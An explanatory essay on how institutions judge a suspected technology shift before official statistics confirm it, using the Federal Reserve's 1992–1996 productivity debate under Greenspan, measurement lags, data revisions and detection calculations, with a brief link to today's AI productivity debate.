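# Acting on a suspected technology shift before the statistics confirm it

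## What it means to act before the figures confirm

Institutions sometimes have to decide whether a new technology has changed the economy while official statistics still show no sign of it. The best-documented case is the decision on interest rates that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, faced in September 1996. Firms across the country were reporting large gains from computers and new equipment, but the published productivity figures showed almost none. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, believed the firms' reports were more accurate than the figures. The committee that sets rates left them unchanged.

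Much of the other news that month pointed towards an interest rate rise. Unemployment had fallen to 5.1% in August, its lowest rate in seven years, as Tran reported in *How the Fed helped the US* (1996), and pay was growing faster than a year earlier. Such conditions had usually led to higher inflation, yet consumer prices excluding food and energy were rising slightly more slowly than before. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996), officials had heard "widespread reports" of major productivity gains in numerous industries, while measures for the whole economy "showed only weak gains". Output per hour had grown by an average of 0.89% a year between 1989 and 1995, based on the data available that September. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) gives the average after later revisions as 1.51%.

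A technology shift is a lasting change, caused by new technology, in what an economy, a rival or an attacker can do. Its early signs are reports, orders, profits, test results or incidents that suggest a shift before official or systematic figures show it. Many early signs are anecdotal evidence, meaning accounts from individual firms or people who were not chosen as a representative sample. For example, an executive may correctly tell a central banker that new software has halved the time a job takes at the firm, but this may be a poor guide to the whole economy because firms whose software failed have less reason to talk about it.

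### What the committee does with an interest rate

The Federal Open Market Committee, or FOMC, sets American interest rates. Its voters are the members of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and, in rotation, four of the eleven presidents of the other regional banks. All the regional presidents attend and speak, whether or not they vote, and they report what they have heard from businesses in their districts. This is one way anecdotal evidence reaches a committee that otherwise works from statistics and forecasts.

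The FOMC sets a target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate banks pay to borrow from one another overnight. Changes in it quickly affect the rates on short-term business loans and floating-rate mortgages, and also affect long-term borrowing costs, share prices and the exchange rate. When rates go up, a house or a new factory costs more to finance, so people and firms spend less. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to aim for maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy*, an official guide for the public, when demand exceeds what the economy can produce, unemployment falls to a level that cannot last, inflation rises, and the FOMC raises rates to bring demand back down.

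The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee tries to raise rates before inflation arrives, because spending takes time to respond to a rate change. At the September 1996 meeting, one side argued that waiting might force harsher rises later and damage the Federal Reserve's reputation for controlling inflation. Gary Stern, the president of the Minneapolis bank, voted for a modest rise and lost by eleven votes to one. The inflation that worried him had not appeared in the data, and his case rested on what tight labour markets had led to in the past. Both sides were acting on a suspicion, and they disagreed about which one deserved more weight.

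### Productivity, pay and prices

Productivity matters to the choice because it determines how fast pay can rise before firms have to charge more. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) defines labour productivity as real output (output adjusted for price changes) per hour worked. Unit labour cost is what a business pays its workers, including benefits, to make one unit of output. The BLS's *What is unit labor cost?* explains that this equals pay per hour divided by output per hour, so higher pay raises it and higher productivity lowers it.

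Take a firm that pays $30 an hour and gets ten units an hour from each worker. Each unit costs $3.00 in labour. Now let pay rise by 4%, to $31.20, and productivity by 1%, to 10.1 units. The labour cost of a unit becomes about $3.09, a rise of about 3%. If productivity had grown by 2.5% instead, to 10.25 units, the same pay rise would have brought the cost to about $3.04, a rise of about 1.5%. For small changes the rule is a subtraction:

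growth in unit labour cost ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in labour productivity

Anderson and Kliesen (2011), two economists at the St. Louis Fed, read the verbatim transcripts of FOMC meetings for *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* and found that committee members in the 1990s mostly thought of prices as a markup over unit labour cost. On that view, a firm that wants to protect its margin raises prices by about 3% in the first case and 1.5% in the second. The FOMC now defines stable prices as inflation of 2% a year, so the first case calls for higher interest rates and the second does not. The pay figures are identical in both cases, so the decision depends on which productivity figure the official believes.

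The two numbers in the example are close to the ones in dispute. In its 1996 report, the White House Council of Economic Advisers projected productivity growth of 1.2% a year up to 2002; by 2001 it had raised its projection to 2.3%. Anderson and Kliesen also give an example from 1998, when productivity growth offset nearly all of the rise in pay. Over the four quarters of that year, hourly compensation in American corporations outside finance rose 4%, productivity rose 3.8%, and unit labour cost rose just 0.2%.

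One good year of productivity growth proves little, because output per hour usually jumps when an economy comes out of a recession and firms produce more with the staff they already have. Policymakers care about trend productivity growth, the rate that remains after stripping out the ups and downs of the business cycle, and nobody can observe that directly. The example holds pay growth fixed at 4%, but workers whose output is growing faster will sooner or later ask for more, and once pay growth catches up, unit labour cost grows as fast as it did before. Donald Kohn, then the Federal Reserve's director of monetary affairs, warned the committee in the late 1990s that the favourable effect of faster productivity growth on inflation was temporary. A real shift would have given the FOMC several easier years but would not have ended the problem of inflation.

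### Why a technology can spread before it shows in the totals

Economists already had a phrase for the mismatch of 1996. In July 1987 Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *We'd Better Watch Out* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Solow, 1987). He was reviewing a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, who announced a manufacturing revolution they called programmable automation. They said they did not need to show any break in productivity growth, since that would depend on how effectively firms used the new technology. Solow called this a cop-out. He wrote that everyone felt a technological revolution had taken place, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan.

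People usually quote Solow's line as a puzzle about computers. In the review it was closer to a complaint that people who announce a revolution should be able to explain where its effects are. The complaint was fair, and computers did turn out to matter. *New Economy Briefing*, an analysis of the 1990s boom, reports that Solow had admitted by 2000 that the paradox was obsolete.

Several things can keep the effect out of the totals for years, and the simplest is that the technology is still a small part of the economy. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) reviews the common explanations, the first of which is that computers were not "everywhere" in any economic sense. They made up a small share of national output and of the capital stock, which is all the buildings and equipment in use. One study that Anderson and Kliesen describe followed 517 large companies and found that information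 technology was about 2% of their tangible assets in 1987 and 8% in 1996. Suppose a new tool is used in one-twentieth of all working hours and raises output per hour in that work by 20% over two years. That is a large change for the people doing the work, but it raises national productivity by only 1%, or half a percentage point a year, which is less than the later correction to the 1989–95 average.

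Reorganisation also takes time. In *Technological advances and productivity*, a speech given three weeks after the September meeting, Greenspan (1996) borrowed an example from Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. Steam engines drove factory machinery through vertically turning belts, so owners had built their factories tall and narrow. When they put electric motors into the same buildings, the old layout limited what the motors could do. The large gains came only after firms built plants that spread out horizontally, and the motors took about a generation to lift productivity measurably across manufacturing. Cars also did little for industry until there were highways and service stations. In Wiseman's *'90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House* (2026), Martin Baily, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton, says that change is expensive and risky,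 and that managers do not understand the new technology well and have to train their staff.

Some of the effect may already exist but go unmeasured. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, which requires a unit that stays the same from year to year. Steel and copper have such a unit, but Greenspan asked what the unit of software was, or of a cataract operation whose whole procedure had changed within twenty years. If the index misses an improvement in quality, measured output and productivity are too low. Investment is also undercounted. When a firm spends a year retraining staff and rebuilding its systems, it uses hours now to raise later output, but conventional accounts include the hours and leave out most of what the firm has built. Until a 1999 revision, the American national accounts did not treat software spending as investment. Economists call the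 resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity is below its true level in the early years of a major technology and above it later.

It is also possible that the gains do not exist. Greenspan raised this possibility in the same speech, asking whether all the frenetic activity was "mere wheel spinning". He rejected it for the economy as a whole, but he had told colleagues the previous December that firms were wasting a lot of their effort on computers. Weak statistics are consistent with both the early years of a real shift and a fashion that produces no gains.

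Weak figures are poor evidence against a technology shift in its first few years, but stronger evidence a decade later. Suppose an official starts with even odds that a shift has begun, and that the figures look weak nine times in ten when there is no shift. Because of the lags just described, they will still look weak eight times in ten in the first few years of a real shift. Weak figures should then lower the official's probability of a shift only from 50% to about 47%. A decade later the lags should have run out, and a real shift might leave the figures looking weak only one time in ten. Weak figures would then lower the probability from 50% to 10%. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a 2026 commentary on artificial intelligence (AI), applies the early part of this reasoning to the present, arguing that lagging productivity growth is not evidence that progress in AI is slow.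 The later part matters just as much, because someone who believes in a shift but never says when the figures should improve is doing what annoyed Solow.

### The two errors

An institution that suspects a technology shift risks a false alarm if it acts and the shift turns out not to be real, or a late response if it waits for confirmation and the shift turns out to be real.

"Acting" here means departing from the course that the published figures support. In 1996 those figures showed weak productivity growth and rising pay, which, taken at face value, supported a rate rise. The FOMC therefore acted on the suspected shift by leaving the rate alone, while a committee that waited for the statistics to confirm the shift would have raised it in the meantime. The table gives the four possible outcomes and what each would have meant for the Federal Reserve.

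| | The shift is real | The shift is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Acted on early signs** (held the rate) | Timely response: the economy keeps growing without extra inflation | False alarm: inflation builds, and later rate rises have to be harsher |
| **Waited for the figures** (raised the rate) | Late response: the rise fights inflation that was not coming, at the cost of output and jobs | Justified wait: the rise comes in time and inflation stays low |

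Anderson and Kliesen frame the two errors as questions the committee had faced since the early 1980s. How much inflation should it risk on the chance that a rise in productivity will last? And how much output would the country lose if it raised rates instead?

One of the two mistakes is often easier to see afterwards. Inflation appears in a monthly index, but no index measures the goods and jobs lost when a central bank raises rates too early, so the bank could go for years without learning of its mistake. Elsewhere the imbalance can run the other way. If a defence ministry spends money because it suspects a new weapon, and the weapon never appears, everyone can see the waste. Officials who mainly fear visible mistakes will tend to risk the hidden one, regardless of which is more likely. A good outcome also doesn't prove that the decision was good, because an official with poor reasons for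 expecting a shift will sometimes be right.

Greenspan died on 22 June 2026, aged 100, and the Federal Reserve is now debating AI in much the same terms. At its November conference, a chief executive told the current chairman, Kevin Warsh, that AI had made the company's engineers five times more productive (Brown, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, 2026). Meanwhile, many of Warsh's colleagues were signalling support for further rate rises after inflation picked up (Rugaber, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, 2026). Governments face a similar problem, the evidence dilemma, over the dangers of AI. They can act early on weak evidence, or wait for better evidence and risk being too late to act.

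## How long official figures take to show a shift

If firms report a technology shift while productivity figures remain weak, an official needs to know whether the figures have had time to reflect it. Economists now date the rise in American trend productivity growth to about 1995, but the published data did not clearly show it until mid-1998, and most professional forecasters did not substantially change their long-run estimates until 2000.

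### How statisticians build output per hour

To measure labor productivity, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) divides real output by hours worked. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which prepares the American national accounts, calculates that output from businesses' sales and price indexes. The hours come mainly from a monthly survey of employers, according to *The accuracy of the BLS productivity measures* (Dean 1999), written by the BLS official then in charge of the productivity figures. That survey records the hours firms pay for, so the BLS uses a second, small survey to convert them into hours people actually work.

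Suppose an industry's sales rise by 5% and its hours by 1%. If the price index rises by 3%, real output grows by about 1.9% and output per hour by about 0.9%. But if part of the measured price increase reflected better quality, and prices actually rose by 2%, output per hour grew by about 1.9%. The one-point error in the price index roughly halved measured productivity growth, and it can't be detected from the sales or hours figures.

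In 1997, parts of the consumer price index were used to adjust about 57% of measured business output for inflation. A commission appointed by the US Senate concluded that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 points a year. If so, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) was understating output growth by about 0.6 points. The BLS disputed much of this, but its own research supported a bias of about 0.2 points from the formula it used to combine individual prices.

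Productivity is hardest to measure in services. For about 14% of business output, statisticians had no good price index and estimated output partly from inputs. In banking, the BEA projected much of the output from employees' hours. If estimated output rises exactly as fast as hours, measured productivity growth is zero, even if banks install more cash machines. Economists had no agreed definition of what a bank produces, which a better method would need. Dean lists five ways researchers had treated bank deposits, including as an input, as an output and as both.

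Two BLS economists, William Gullickson and Michael Harper, looked for the effects in 34 industries. They estimated multifactor productivity, which is output relative to labour, capital and other inputs together, and found that it fell between 1977 and 1992 in 11 of the industries, nine of them in services. Fifteen years of decline in so many industries is hard to believe. When they replaced the negative rates with zero, their estimate of productivity growth for private business as a whole rose by 0.4 percentage points a year. Dean thought the official figures probably understated productivity growth somewhat, but saw no basis for saying by how much.

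Such errors support Greenspan's position less than they first appear to. If statisticians understate growth by half a point every year, measured growth still rises by a full point when true growth does. The error hides a shift only if it grows, which will happen if the gains from the new technology fall mainly in the industries that statisticians measure worst. Something like this seems to have happened in the 1990s. *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2005) reports that the first figures for services showed no acceleration, as the Federal Reserve economists Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman also reported in 1999. By 2005, the revised data showed that trend growth in services had more than doubled around 1995.

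### What the figures showed at the time

The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) compares first-published and revised figures for productivity growth. As first published, four-quarter growth fell from 3.4% in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4% a year later. In the revised data, it rose from 1.6% to 2.5%. The revisions lowered the 1995 figure by 1.8 points and raised the 1996 figure by 2.1, so anyone who had assumed that the official numbers were too low would have been right about 1996 but wrong about 1995.

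These revisions were large, but revisions of a point or more were common. Anderson and Kliesen compared first-published growth rates from 1985 to 2005 with the latest ones. For the nonfarm business sector, the average revision, ignoring direction, was about 1.0 point for four-quarter rates and about 1.8 points for single-quarter rates expressed as annual rates. Upward and downward revisions to the four-quarter rates nearly cancelled out, so adding a standard correction to new figures would not have improved them. Anderson and Kliesen also repeat the economist Zvi Griliches's warning that small revisions don't necessarily mean good data. Manufacturing figures change a lot soon after publication because good information arrives quickly. For services, statisticians fill more of the gaps by extrapolation, and the corrections come years later.

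*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the data available to economists each January, along with published estimates of the long-run trend. The table gives some of these numbers, in per cent a year. The trend estimates come from the Council of Economic Advisers, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a poll of mostly private economists.

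| Early in | Published growth for 1994 | Published growth for 1996 | Council's trend | CBO's trend | Forecasters' trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1998 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The 1994 figure jumped between 1999 and 2000 because the BEA began to count software as investment in its revision of October 1999. Until then it had treated software that a business bought as an intermediate input, like electricity or paper, which the buyer uses up in making something else. Final output leaves out such purchases to avoid counting them twice. The BEA decided that software was more like a lorry, which is included because it lasts for years.

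The change raised growth as well as the level of output, because software spending was growing faster than the rest of the economy. Suppose output without software rises from 1,000 to 1,030, or 3%, while software spending rises from 10 to 12. With software included, output rises from 1,010 to 1,042, or about 3.2%. Hours worked are the same under either measure, so the whole difference shows up in productivity growth.

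This revision brought the statistics into line with Greenspan on average growth in 1989–95, but it is misleading to credit it with revealing the acceleration, as people often do. Published growth for 1996 had already gone from 0.7% to 2.5% by January 1999, nine months before the software change. Edge and colleagues quote an official estimate that the new methods added 0.4 points a year to output growth in 1987–94 and only 0.2 points in 1995–98. On those numbers, the revision made the rise in growth after 1995 look slightly smaller. It still mattered for interest rates, because the FOMC had to subtract the level of productivity growth from pay growth, and that level was now higher for the whole decade.

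### How slowly the forecasters moved

The council's estimate barely changed for four years and then rose by 0.7 points in a single year. The professional forecasters did much the same, going from 1.7% in early 1999 to 2.4% a year later. Individual experts were no quicker to raise their estimates. In 1997 Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist who had recently been the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, put trend growth at 1.1%. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University estimated 1.85% in 1999, 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003. Some forecasters then raised their estimates too far. The CBO went up to 2.7% in 2001 and returned to 2.2% the following year, after a recession.

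Edge and colleagues asked whether this was stubbornness or a sensible reading of the data. They compared the forecasts with a simple learning rule, the Kalman filter, which in this case says:

new trend estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

If the old estimate is 1.2% and the latest year brings growth of 2.8%, the new estimate is about 1.4%. The rule moves the estimate slowly because most of a single year's change in growth is temporary. After a permanent rise in growth, even without noise, the estimate would cover 46% of the distance to the new rate in five years and 70% in ten.

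When applied to the data available at the time, the rule reproduced the forecasts well, including the dip in 1997 and the jump in 2000. The researchers concluded that economists did not raise their estimates sooner because the figures through 1998 did not justify it.

They also ran the rule on the revised data of 2004. With those data the estimate for early 1997 would have been 1.7%, against 1.0% in real time, which is a big difference for a committee setting interest rates. But the revised-data estimate was also 1.7% in 1995, and had risen only to 1.8% by 1999. Better data would have given the FOMC a higher number but no sign of a recent change.

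### How many quarters a test needs

Even perfect figures take years to show a shift, because growth in output per hour varies so much from quarter to quarter. In *Tracking the New Economy*, Kahn and Rich (2003) found that since the Second World War this growth had averaged an annual rate of 2.2% outside farming, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3.9 points. Quarters with growth above 5% or below zero were common.

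A simple test shows what that spread does. Suppose trend growth rises by δ points and stays there. An official averages growth over the n quarters since the rise, and declares a shift if the average is well above the old trend. If a single quarter has standard deviation σ, an average of n quarters has standard deviation σ/√n. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the official must set the bar 1.645 of these standard deviations above the old trend. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, the new trend must lie a further 0.842 above the bar. So δ has to equal 2.487 × σ/√n, which gives:

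n = (2.487 × σ / δ)²

The table uses the measured spread of 3.9 points and, for comparison, a spread of 3 points to represent a calmer economy. The shift in the middle row is roughly the size of the 1990s shift, which Kahn and Rich later estimated as a rise from 1.3% to 2.9%.

| Rise in trend growth | Quarters needed if σ = 3.9 | Quarters needed if σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 94 (over 23 years) | 56 (14 years) |
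| 1.6 points | 37 (about 9 years) | 22 (5½ years) |
| 2 points | 24 (6 years) | 14 (3½ years) |

Annual data give a somewhat shorter wait. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.6 points for yearly growth, which by the same formula means 14 to 16 years to detect a one-point rise. This estimate is a little too short, because the formula treats yearly growth rates as independent when each overlaps with the next. A fair range for a one-point rise is about 14 to 24 years.

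Most of the other assumptions also make the test look better than it is. The calculation assumes that the rise is sudden, that the official knows when it began and looks only once, and that nobody revises the data. An official who repeats the test every quarter will raise a false alarm far more often than one time in twenty. The formula also treats the old trend as known. If the official has to estimate it from the 88 quarters between 1974 and 1995, with a spread of 3.9, the chance of detecting a one-point rise never exceeds 78%, however long the wait. The spread of 3.9 does include past changes in the trend, which makes the test look worse, but removing them only lowers the 94 quarters to about 90.

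A central bank could accept a false alarm rate above 5%, but even at 20% it would need 43 quarters, or nearly 11 years, to detect a one-point rise. Under the original test, the chance of detecting such a rise after three years is only 22%. The test would therefore miss it nearly eight times in ten, about the rate assumed in the earlier example of the official with even odds.

The calculation also makes the council look less slow. As of January 1999, published growth was 2.5% for 1996, 1.4% for 1997 and 2.1% for 1998. The average was 0.8 points above the council's old estimate of 1.2%, but three-year averages vary by about 0.9 points through chance alone.

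### What economists could have detected at the time

An official can detect a shift sooner by using more than productivity data. Kahn and Rich drew on growth theory, which implies that output per hour, real pay per hour and consumer spending per hour worked share the same long-run trend. More productive workers earn more, and people who earn more spend more. Their statistical model assumes that this trend switches between a fast and a slow state, and they used all three measures to estimate the probability of being in each.

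One study found that productivity data alone could not establish that the economy had switched to faster growth, even after allowing for the business cycle. Adding data on pay and spending made the probability of a switch fairly high, but only once the data ran through the end of 1999.

In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), Kahn and Rich re-estimated the probability of fast growth using the data available each August. The probability rose distinctly with the 1998 data, and with the 1999 data it almost matched the estimate made in hindsight. Kahn and Rich put the delay at under two years, counting from 1997, when their model places the switch to fast growth. Counting from 1995, the delay was three or four years. They also designed the model after the event, knowing that trend growth had fallen once and risen once since the war, while a forecaster in 1996 would have had to pick that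 model from many others. Bad data also affected the model. From mid-2005 it gave about a year of warnings that slow growth was returning, because pay figures were weak, and the warnings stopped after the BLS revised those figures upwards.

Using more kinds of data does not always make estimates more reliable. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, studied the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and its trend. Measuring it raises the same problem as detecting a technology shift, because a run of strong growth may be a boom or a new trend. They applied eight methods to American output data as they stood in each quarter from 1965 to 1997, and compared the results with estimates from the data of 2000. The later corrections were about as large as the gaps. Two of the methods also used inflation, which theory links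 to the gap, and were no more reliable.

To find the cause, they reran the methods on the final data but cut the series off at each date, which ruled out data revisions. Most of the error remained, mainly because the trend is hardest to estimate at the end of a series, where officials always have to estimate it. They give no delay in years, but their evidence suggests that the errors faded slowly. An estimate that was too high in one quarter was very likely to be too high in the next, and only later growth figures could correct it.

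Goto and colleagues reached a similar result for productivity itself. They estimated how uncertain an analyst should be about trend growth in a given year as data accumulate. About two-thirds of the original uncertainty remained after statisticians had published and fully revised that year's figure, and about a quarter remained after twelve more years of data. Faster and more accurate statistics would therefore shorten the wait only a little. Their real-time estimates showed changes in trend a few years late, and around recessions sometimes showed changes that later data did not confirm.

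In one model, the estimates usually settled after about five years. Official estimates can take longer. The Congressional Budget Office first estimated trend growth in multifactor productivity for 1999 at 1.3%, and its estimate after a 2021 revision was about twice that.

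## Gathering and testing early signs: the Federal Reserve, 1992 to 1996

Greenspan looked for other evidence of a technology shift because the productivity figures would take years to show one. He first made the case to the FOMC in 1992, four years before the September meeting, and the transcripts record his evidence and his colleagues' responses.

### Catch-up or a higher trend

The American economy came out of recession in March 1991, and output then grew with little increase in hours worked. In August 1992 Greenspan asked David Stockton, an economist on the Federal Reserve Board's staff, whether trend productivity growth might exceed the 1% a year the staff assumed. Stockton said it might, but that he wouldn't bet on it. Productivity gains so far were no larger than the usual rebound after a recession would produce if the trend were 1%.

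On 22 December Greenspan gave the committee two possible explanations, in remarks that Anderson and Kliesen reprint at length. One was that firms were catching up. They had reached the bottom of the recession producing much less per hour than their staff and equipment allowed, so they could raise output per hour by using these more efficiently, until they reached the limit. The other was that long-run productivity growth had risen. He said companies had bought computing power for years but got little from it because they lacked the software to use it, and that this software had arrived in the previous five or six years.

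At first, catch-up after a recession and a rise in trend growth predict the same thing. Suppose a firm could make 100 units an hour but was making only 96 at the bottom of the recession. Catching up adds about 4% to its productivity over a couple of years and then stops. A rise in trend growth from 1% to 3% a year also adds about 4% over two years, but the gain keeps growing. Productivity grew by 3% in 1992, which fitted either explanation.

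Greenspan leaned towards the higher trend partly because of what a group of manufacturers told him and Gerald Corrigan, then president of the New York Fed, over breakfast. They said that their restructuring had only just begun. One guest, an old friend, said his company used to sell electric motors for steel rolling mills but now thought in terms of complete computer systems for running a plant. Anecdotal evidence is useful here because no statistical agency asks suppliers how their idea of their product has changed. But this story covered only what one company sold. It gave no figure for output per hour in steel mills, and most Americans worked in services.

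He also cautioned the committee that managers might be avoiding hiring for reasons unrelated to technology, because health insurance and training had made new employees expensive. The unusual growth of temporary work fitted that idea. As a rough test, he said that if the economy grew as fast as the staff forecast, either employment would soon have to rise sharply or the committee was "badly missing" a change in the trend. He warned that they would not know for a while.

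### Doubting the figures

In the first half of 1993 employment rose while the published productivity of American business fell at a rate of 1½% and then 2½%. By Greenspan's own reasoning, this test result favoured the catch-up explanation.

In September 1993 he questioned the figures instead. Anderson and Kliesen (2010) quote his reasons in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)*. Employment and hours were rising in both the survey of employers and the survey of households, which were about as independent as two measures could be, and he did not find it credible that productivity had fallen at the same time. "Something is wrong with the data system," he said. He expected better data, in a year or two, to show a stronger economy. He guessed that output was growing by at least 2% a year, and conceded that he might appear to be choosing the number to suit the policy he wanted.

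Two independent surveys gave similar figures for hours, but this supported the argument less than it seemed to, because Greenspan's complaint was about output, which neither survey measured. Firms that had put off hiring for two years would be likely to hire heavily once they ran out of easy productivity gains, and their output per hour would then fall for a time.

Wayne Angell, a member of the Board of Governors, kept making a better argument. Productivity in manufacturing was growing at 4½% to 5%, so if total productivity was falling, it had to be falling fast in the rest of the economy. Somebody was "doing very, very poorly", Angell said in August 1993, and nobody had spotted who. He had been saying much the same since 1986, when Paul Volcker, Greenspan's predecessor, teased him by asking whether more computers didn't mean less productivity. But an error in the statistics that was already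 there in 1986 cannot by itself explain something new in 1993.

By December 1995 Greenspan had a fuller account, which he called a broad hypothesis. He said that technological changes of this size came perhaps once in fifty or a hundred years. Such a change should appear in the productivity data, he argued, but it was hard to find there, mainly because "the data are lousy". The accounts counted a blast furnace as investment but ignored a company's spending on training its own staff, even though share prices reflected the value of both. He also cited Paul David's research on how slowly factories had adapted to electric power. He said that the committee would probably not be sure he was right for five to ten years, and that it was unclear how the idea should affect policy.

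Unlike the people Solow criticized, Greenspan gave a date, but it was five to ten years away. The FOMC meets eight times a year, so it would make 40 to 80 interest rate decisions before it found out whether he was right.

At the same meeting he gave another explanation for low inflation. New technology had made workers afraid that their skills would become obsolete, so they accepted smaller pay rises in return for security, and some signed contracts for five or six years. This explanation does not depend on a gain in productivity. He still held it eleven months later, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Federal Open Market Committee Meeting* (1996) for 13 November, and gave it up only in 1999.

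### What the other signs could show

Laurence Meyer, who joined the Board of Governors in 1996, later wrote that Greenspan's view came mainly from his many business contacts and his belief that the official data missed the effects of information technology. At the November 1996 meeting, several regional presidents also passed on reports from their contacts that firms found it very hard or impossible to raise prices, and two said their contacts were adamant about it. These reports were good evidence about inflation over the next few months but not about productivity, because firms also find it hard to raise prices when imports are cheap or competitors have spare capacity. Jerry Jordan, president of the Cleveland Fed, relayed a steel executive's report that described both productivity gains and these other pressures. New mills were far more productive than old ones and were setting the price,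 but domestic demand was flat, imports were a problem, and the older mills faced very difficult times. An official who heard only from the new mills would have formed a very different view of the industry.

In *Improving our Understanding of Productivity*, a speech to business economists, Greenspan (2000) said that the earliest sign came in 1993, two years after the recession, when orders for high-technology equipment rose unexpectedly. Plant managers must have expected high returns. Orders have an advantage over interviews because a manager who places one is spending money. But an order only reflects what the manager expects. Quality-adjusted prices of information technology had been falling by about 20% a year for three decades, which would have raised orders even if the machines were no more useful than before. Greenspan was also speaking in 2000, after the boom had shown which signs were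 worth remembering.

His most persuasive evidence was that profit margins rose from 1995 into 1997 while inflation fell. If prices are rising slowly and profit is taking a larger share of them, costs per unit must be rising even more slowly, and he thought the most likely cause was faster productivity growth. For example, a product sells for $100 and costs $90 to make. The next year its price rises 2% to $102, and the margin widens from 10% to 11%. The cost per unit is now about $90.78, a rise of only 0.9%. If hourly pay rose 3.5% and other costs moved in line with labour costs, output per hour must have risen about 2.6%.

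The implied rise in productivity depends heavily on the numbers used. If the margin widens by only half a point and pay grows by 2.9%, the growth rate of the employment cost index in the third quarter of 1996, the implied rise is about 1.4%, and the staff's trend estimate no longer looks absurd. Lower interest payments or cheaper materials would also have widened margins with no change in output per hour. William McDonough, Corrigan's successor at the New York Fed, told the November meeting that profitability was beginning to turn down. His economists had found no convincing reason to think that productivity gains were absorbing higher labour costs.

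Susan Phillips, another governor, pointed out that with low unemployment and upward pressure on wages, the committee should have been seeing lower profits, higher prices or better productivity, and it was seeing none of them. Wages, profits, prices and productivity are linked by arithmetic, so at least one of the figures had to be wrong, but the arithmetic did not show which.

In 1992 Greenspan pointed to Microsoft's share price as a sign of how valuable software had become. The price showed that investors expected customers to keep buying software, but not that the software was making those customers more productive. In November 1996 Lawrence Lindsey, a Federal Reserve governor, was alarmed by the stock market. Share prices had risen 69% since 1992, and profits 63%. By his reckoning, this implied that investors expected profits to grow by 13% a year for another five years, while total spending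 in the economy was growing by 4.2%. A believer in the technology shift could answer that faster productivity growth would deliver those profits, but anyone who uses the shift to explain share prices can't also use share prices as evidence for the shift.

David's research on the history of electric power explained why a real technology shift might not appear in the figures for decades. The weak figures therefore counted less against Greenspan's hypothesis, but the research could not show that computers were a similar case.

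**Studies of individual firms.** Better evidence existed in 1993, when Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt wrote a paper that they presented at several workshops, including one at the Federal Reserve. Earlier researchers had looked for unusually high share returns among companies that spent heavily on computers, found none, and concluded that computers added nothing. Brynjolfsson and Hitt replied that investors would already have bid up the shares of any company known to use computers well, so its later returns would be ordinary. They instead used five annual surveys of several hundred large firms, from 1987 to 1991, to estimate how output varied with computer capital, holding other inputs constant. An extra dollar of computer capital was associated with about 81 cents of extra output a year, or a net return of close to 50% after allowing about 30 cents for depreciation.

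A return that large is compatible with weak national figures because firms owned so few computers. If a company with $100 million of output and $2 million of computers bought another $500,000 worth, then at 81 cents of extra output per dollar its output would rise by about $400,000, or 0.4%. But the study was not evidence of a recent shift. Its data ended in 1991, before Greenspan thought the change had become visible, and it covered only large companies. A net return of 50% is also suspiciously high, since firms should have kept buying computers until it fell. Probably the estimate included the benefits of retraining and reorganisation but not their cost, or well-run firms happened to buy more computers. The study seems to have had little influence on the committee, since Anderson and Kliesen found that members very rarely discussed academic research when setting policy.

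### The staff's case for doubt

The Board's staff heard the same stories and kept their trend estimate near 1%. They had good reason not to raise it just because executives sounded enthusiastic. In the early 1980s, after another recession, many people had announced a new trend of 2% or more that never arrived. The staff had resisted then, with an estimate of about 1¼%, and later data put the decade's average at 1.4%.

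The staff agreed with Greenspan that the data were poor. In November 1996 Stockton told the committee that the consumer price index probably overstated inflation by between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points a year. But the staff disagreed with Greenspan about whether something had recently changed. They argued that nobody had shown them evidence of a change that a normal recovery could not explain.

Their caution, however, tended to make their forecasts too low. Anderson and Kliesen compared the staff's forecasts with the first-published figures for the 1980s and 1990s and found that the staff underpredicted productivity growth more often, and by larger amounts, than they overpredicted it. In February 1997 the staff estimated that productivity had grown at a 2½% rate in the latest quarter, yet they cut their trend estimate from 1.1% to 0.9%. One quarter is weak evidence about a trend, but it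 is hard to see why a strong quarter should have lowered the estimate.

### The test: splitting the total

In 1996 Greenspan, frustrated with the published data, asked two economists on the Board's staff to calculate productivity separately for different kinds of business. This was a good way to look for errors, because an error of half a percentage point in a national total can go unnoticed for years, but if it all comes from one part of the economy, the figure for that part may be obviously wrong.

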